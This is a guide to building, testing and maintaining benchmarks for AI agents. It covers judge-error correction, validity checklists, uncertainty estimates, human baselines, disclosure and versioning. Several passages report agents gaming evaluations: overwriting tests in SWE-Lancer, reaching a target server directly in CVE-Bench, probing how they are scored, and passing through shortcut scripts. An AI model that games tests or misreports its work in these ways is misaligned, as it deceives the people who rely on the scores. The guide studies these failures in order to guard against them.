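For pass-or-fail grades, the builder can get a slightly better estimate by splitting the sample by the judge's verdict, as in the earlier example with experts and the travel rubric. People passed 41 of the 52 plans that the judge passed (79%) and 4 of the 48 that it failed (8%). The judge passed exactly half of all the plans, so the estimate is the average of the two rates, about 44%, with a standard error of about 3.7 points.

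Splitting is also safer when the judge is bad. If the judge guessed at random, subtracting the averages would increase the standard error to about 7 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. With splitting, the standard error would stay at about 5 points.

To compare several agents, the builder needs people to grade a sample of each agent's plans, because the judge may be more lenient with some agents than with others. At 20 minutes a plan, grading 100 plans takes about 33 hours per agent. If that takes too long, the builder can grade fewer plans and publish a wider interval. Using one agent's correction for all of them would save more time, but it would assume that the judge is equally lenient with every agent.

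## Testing the benchmark, reporting its scores and keeping it valid

Correcting for a judge's errors doesn't help if a task is impossible or if the agent can open a file that contains the answer. A builder can find these faults by grading deliverables whose correct score is clear and by reading what real agents did in trial runs. It's best to do both before recording official scores.

### Submissions with a known score

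The table gives examples for the retreat near Lyon and for reproducing a paper.

| Submission | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's complete solution | Full marks | The task is impossible or the grader is too strict |
| An empty file, or the starting files unchanged | Zero | Agents can earn credit for doing nothing |
| A correct but unusual solution, such as a farmhouse instead of a hotel | Full marks | The grader expects one particular solution |
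| A plausible but wrong solution, such as code that tests a model on its own training data | Fails the relevant criteria | The grader is judging appearances |
| A shortcut, such as a script that prints the paper's published numbers | Zero | Agents can score without doing the work |

Someone who hasn't seen the rubric should produce the unusual solution. The shortcuts are meant to reveal what the grader would miss, so whoever designs them should study the rubric closely first.

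*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 software changes that uses such tests. Before release, every expert solution had to score 100%, and the untouched repository and a change with no effect had to score zero. Nearly half the tasks also include alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions that the grader must classify correctly.

Running a benchmark's tests on a complete solution and an empty one reveals only large faults in the tests. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they can't read. Every test had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy, but a test that checks only the program's version number could do both and still measure almost nothing. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks from the company Vetto on the same premise, therefore adds checks for duplicated tests, poor environments, cheating and unfairness.

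A grader that fails all 30 of the plausible but wrong plans it is tested on could still pass up to about 10% of such plans.

The agent's tools need testing too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined the 25 tools that change stored data in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. At least five behaved differently from their descriptions, so an agent could follow the instructions correctly and still get the wrong result. The paper recommends that graders check the stored data instead of relying on a tool's success message.

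Next, the builder can run a few agents and read complete records of what they did, starting with the surprising results if there isn't time to read them all. An easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard tasks, those may have a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning results. Pilot runs exposed several shortcuts, which the team then closed. The team also uses a second agent to look for cheating in every record, having first checked its verdicts against human ones.

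### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* organises many of these tests into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two conditions for a trustworthy score:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

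The leftover results files in CORE-Bench broke task validity, and a grader that rejects correct code because of a variable's name breaks outcome validity.

The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows some of the flaws and the size of the errors.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Reported effect |
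|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline service) | An empty response counts as a success when the agent should refuse a request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | The tests miss important cases | Wrong repairs can pass on 5.2% of problems |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
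| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores are about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites have changed since release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

These effects aren't directly comparable. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could gain from the flaw, not how much it raised any real agent's score. The OSWorld figure of 28% may be an upper limit. It equals the share of Chrome tasks that were broken (13 of 46), so the agent would have lost that many points only if it could have solved all 13.

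On τ-bench, an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than an agent that does nothing. The paper gives the flaw of rewarding an inactive agent as an example of poor task validity, and also lists it as a failure of two outcome checks. The builder can fix it by requiring the agent to give the customer the correct reason for refusing.

When many agents have nearly the same score, a few undeserved passes can change their ranking. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong.

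The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One type of attack makes a database pause and measures the delay. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass without causing any pause. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also succeeded suspiciously often at another type of attack, and the team found that the agents could reach the target server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

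The assessment gave one point for each check a benchmark satisfied, but the total doesn't show how serious the failures are. A benchmark that satisfies every check except keeping the tests away from agents could have a high total even though the scores agents get on it are meaningless. Listing the failed checks and estimating the effect of each is more useful.

In SWE-Lancer, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and replace the files in it without the password. METR's August 2026 investigation found that agents had tried to find out how they were scored, so builders need to keep grading material where agents can't reach it. The safest method is to stop the agent, copy its deliverable to a fresh machine, and only then add the tests.

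### A shortcut that worked on all eight tasks

A benchmark can also have the right answers and still fail to test the intended skill. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, recommends starting from existing tasks and tools so that builders can spend their time on expertise and validation. The guide is from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes the guide's worked example.

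A physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse samples of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Laser light scattered from a sample gives a spectrum with several peaks, and the ratio between two of them indicates how many defects the sample has. The agent is supposed to fit a curve to the measured points of each peak and then calculate the ratio.

The team tested the grader with a script that read the height of each peak without fitting anything. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The team then added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

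A ratio can hide such a shortcut. In an invented example, the fitted peaks have heights of 40 and 80, but the script reads them as 44 and 88. The ratio is 0.5 in both cases, although both of the script's heights are wrong.

Whether the script should fail depends on the claim. If the laboratory needs the fitted curves, the new check is right. If it needs only the ratio, the builder could instead add spectra with noise or overlapping peaks, where reading the heights gives the wrong ratio. The shortcut would then fail, while any method that finds the right ratio would still pass.

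The records were also more informative than the score. The team ran each model 24 times, three times on each task. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs, a pass rate of 46%, but 11 of those failures had no results file. In the 13 runs that did produce a file, it got the fit right 11 times. The low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the model was bad at analysing spectra, and its developer should start by finding out why the files were missing.

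Eight artificial spectra are enough to show how to test a benchmark, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

### What *How to Create a Benchmark* adds

The checklist and the Hugging Face guide focus mostly on whether a score is correct. In *How to Create a Benchmark* (December 2026), Steunebrink also asks whether the task is worth setting. Steunebrink recommends tasks that have real business or industrial value, that experts write or specify, and that are neither too easy nor too hard for the best current models. Steunebrink also recommends reporting where agents fail as well as their average score.

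There is broad agreement on testing benchmarks. The checklist and the paper both recommend a pilot that compares an LLM judge with human judges. The paper also recommends submitting deliverables with known scores. It uses ExpertCrowd-SWE as an example.

The advice on difficulty is more debatable. A benchmark that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't distinguish between them, so some selection for difficulty is useful. But, as with BrowseComp, selecting hard tasks makes the set less representative of ordinary work. Pigott selected the final 100 tasks for difficulty, so Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% isn't its score on ordinary change requests.

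Selection can also be unfair to the models used for it. Suppose a builder keeps only the tasks that one model failed in a single attempt. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the set includes tasks that the model can often do. Another model of equal ability would not be at this disadvantage. A builder can reduce the problem by using several models and several attempts for selection, and by publishing scores on a random sample of the unfiltered tasks.

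A task can also be hard because it is faulty. When Li and colleagues had models build benchmarks, their review rejected tasks that were hard because of missing evidence, impossible requirements or circular grading. An expert's working solution helps rule out the first two.

The business-value requirement suits a company choosing an agent, but it would exclude some useful benchmarks. For example, there may be no customer for a replication of a published experiment, but other scientists still want to know whether the result holds.

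### Why repeated runs don't replace tasks

Even a carefully tested benchmark gives uncertain scores, because results vary between tasks, runs and graders. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers estimate this uncertainty.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks three times each, with these results:

| Passes out of three | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 7 |

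The agent passes 30 of 60 runs, or 50%. If the builder treats the 60 runs as independent, the 95% interval is about 37% to 63%. That interval is too narrow because an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again, so 60 runs that include repeats of the same task give less information than runs of 60 different tasks.

A better method is to average the agent's scores on each task first. The 20 averages have a standard deviation of about 44 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 9.8 points, so the interval is about 30% to 70%.

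More runs would barely help. The table uses the same example to estimate the uncertainty of other designs.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 20 | 11.4 |
| 20 tasks, three runs each | 60 | 9.8 |
| 20 tasks, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| 60 tasks, one run each | 60 | 6.6 |

With 100 runs per task, the builder would know almost exactly how well the agent does on these 20 tasks, but still wouldn't know how well it would do on others. Repeated runs are worth paying for when the builder wants to measure how consistent an agent is. To estimate its average ability, the builder should spend most of the money on more tasks.

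Tasks aren't always independent either. ReplicationBench has 111 tasks from only 20 papers, and an agent that misunderstands a paper may fail several of its tasks. The builder should average the scores within each paper and treat each paper as one observation.

To compare two agents on the same tasks, the builder can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences. In Pigott's test, Claude Opus 5.5 was 3.6 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the gap wasn't statistically significant even with about 500 runs per model. With 100 tasks, a 3.6-point gap is significant only if the per-task differences have a standard deviation below about 18 points.

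When different people grade different tasks, their errors add to the spread of the scores, so these calculations already account for those errors. But if one LLM judge grades everything, a consistent error affects every task and run, and only a comparison with human grades can reveal it.

The report should also explain how the builder combined the runs. An agent with an independent 50% chance of passing each attempt at any task would score 50% on average. Over three attempts, it would pass 87.5% of the tasks at least once, but only 12.5% all three times. Each figure is reasonable to report, but they aren't comparable. On 80 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, no model got full marks in all five runs.

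### Making the comparison with people fair

A human baseline shows what a good score would be, but only if people and agents face similar conditions. The builder should:

- give both the same request, files and tools, or explain any differences
- have graders mark both without knowing which is which
- recruit people with the skill named in the claim, such as experienced trip organisers and not just anyone who has booked a holiday
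- compare people and agents on the same tasks, if people attempt only some of them
- report how many people took part, how long they worked, what they earned and whether they could use AI.

Human and agent scores should combine attempts in the same way. PaperBench compared the best of three human attempts with an agent's average. If people succeed in 40% of attempts and their results are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 78% of the time.

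Time limits for comparing agents with people need similar care. An agent may do an hour's human work in five minutes, or use far more computing power than a person could afford. Giving both eight hours therefore measures something different from giving both $200. The builder can report performance at several time limits to show whether people or agents gain more from extra time.

When a human baseline is too expensive, other comparisons can help. *Automating ML for Science* names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap in applying the checklist. It compares agents with the published results, which the team reproduced, and with a simple method that only tunes a model's settings. An agent that does no better than this method probably hasn't made a scientific discovery.

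### Cost, agent software and missing details

The software around a model, called a harness, can change the model's score as much as switching to a new model would. PyTorchKR's summary cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which OpenAI models' accuracy was up to 29.9 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex. The gap shrank when agents had more time, so the audit attributes it mainly to the time limit rather than ability. A report should therefore name the harness and its version, state the time limit, and say how many runs reached it.

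Cost matters for the same reason. An agent that costs $2 per task and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $3.33 per success, while one that costs $40 per task and succeeds 63% of the time costs about $63 per success. A leaderboard without costs would rank the second agent higher, though many users would choose the first.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) audits how much well-known benchmark papers disclose about five subjects. The work began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for apparently the same model differed by about ten points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi couldn't tell which score to cite, because the reports used different harnesses and one harness had since changed.

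| Subject | What readers need |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Its version, the tasks used and the grader's version |
| Harness | Its version, instructions, tools, stopping rule and exact environment |
| Model settings | The model, date, sampling settings and rule for combining runs |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money |
| Failures | The number of failures of each kind |

A paper gets 0, 0.5 or 1 for each subject, and its score is the average. The mean score was 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older static ones, which test models with questions or short programming problems. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the environment by its digest, a code calculated from the environment's contents. Some gave only a label, which can stay the same when the contents change.

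The figures are rough because a single auditor scored each paper once, and some decisions could easily have gone the other way. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero on the harness subject because it tested models without a harness. If the auditor had treated that subject as not applicable, the average would have covered four subjects instead of five, and the paper's score would have been a quarter higher.

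The auditor used only the abstract and public repository for two of the agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, because the online papers wouldn't load. This may have lowered the agent benchmarks' average. The missing cost figures are stronger evidence than the exact gap between 0.38 and 0.66.

Full disclosure would give readers a better chance of finding a fault in a benchmark's scoring, but it wouldn't make the scores correct. A paper could describe every detail of τ-bench and still report scores that count empty responses as successes.

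### Leaked answers and stale facts

Publishing tasks lets others inspect them, but models may later train on them. ExpertCrowd-SWE releases 24 tasks with their graders and results, and keeps 76 private. The builder can watch for leaks by comparing each new model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public tasks suggests a leak, especially if older models don't show the same gap.

Comparing scores on public and private tasks won't detect small leaks. If scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks, the difference between the average scores on 24 public and 76 private tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so only a difference of at least about 18 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

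Outsiders can't check private tasks. The Hugging Face guide cites a finding that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. It recommends publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design, even when the tasks stay private. Private tasks can still leak when a builder sends them to a company's model. To prevent this, Google DeepMind has tried running evaluations in secure hardware that hides the tasks from the model's owner and the model from the tasks' owner.

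The facts a task depends on can go out of date even if nothing leaks. The OSWorld tasks broke because the grader looked for particular parts of web pages, which the sites later changed. A builder can catch this by rerunning the expert solutions every month. If a solution that used to pass now fails, something around the task has probably changed. The builder can then update the facts or remove the task, but shouldn't count the task as a failure for agents tested that month.

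### Corrections and version numbers

Users will find faults that the builder missed, so they need a way to report them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reported its findings and proposed repairs to the maintainers of three benchmarks. It couldn't report a fault in a fourth because the maintainers don't accept outside reports.

How much work has to be redone depends on what the correction changes.

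| Correction | What to redo | Example version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording that changes no grades | Nothing | 1.0.1 |
| Grader or criterion fixed | Regrade every agent's stored work | 1.1 |
| Task removed | Recalculate every agent's score without it | 1.2 |
| Request, files or tools changed | Run every agent on the changed tasks again | 2.0 |

If the request changes, agents need to redo the task, because the stored deliverables answer the old request. When regrading is enough, it should include the deliverables that passed, which CORE-Bench's first review left out.

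Each published score should include the benchmark version, and a leaderboard shouldn't rank scores from different versions together. If the builder can't regrade an old agent because nobody kept its work, the agent's score should stay listed under the old version.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways in which checks that slightly alter a benchmark's tasks can go wrong unnoticed. The team introduced one of these faults while repairing its own audit. The paper recommends publishing a history of such errors alongside the results. A benchmark builder can keep such a history in the change log and rerun all submissions with known scores after every repair.

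### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with tests that people had checked by hand. In February 2026 the company argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes.

These faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original developer's solution, a model that has memorized it can pass, while one that writes a different correct fix fails. A higher score may then reflect memorization rather than better programming.

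The audit doesn't show how many of the 500 problems have bad tests, but OpenAI's case doesn't depend on the exact number. Builders can correct the tests and regrade old work, but they can't undo a model's training on the problems, so the only real remedy for the leak is to use new or private ones.

The builder may also need to retire a benchmark because the best agents all score near the maximum, or because its tasks no longer resemble the work people want done. The builder should keep the final version, the agents' work and the change log available so that others can still check old claims. It helps to run several agents on both the old benchmark and its replacement before switching. Otherwise, a drop from 80% to 45% could look like a decline in ability when the new tasks are harder.
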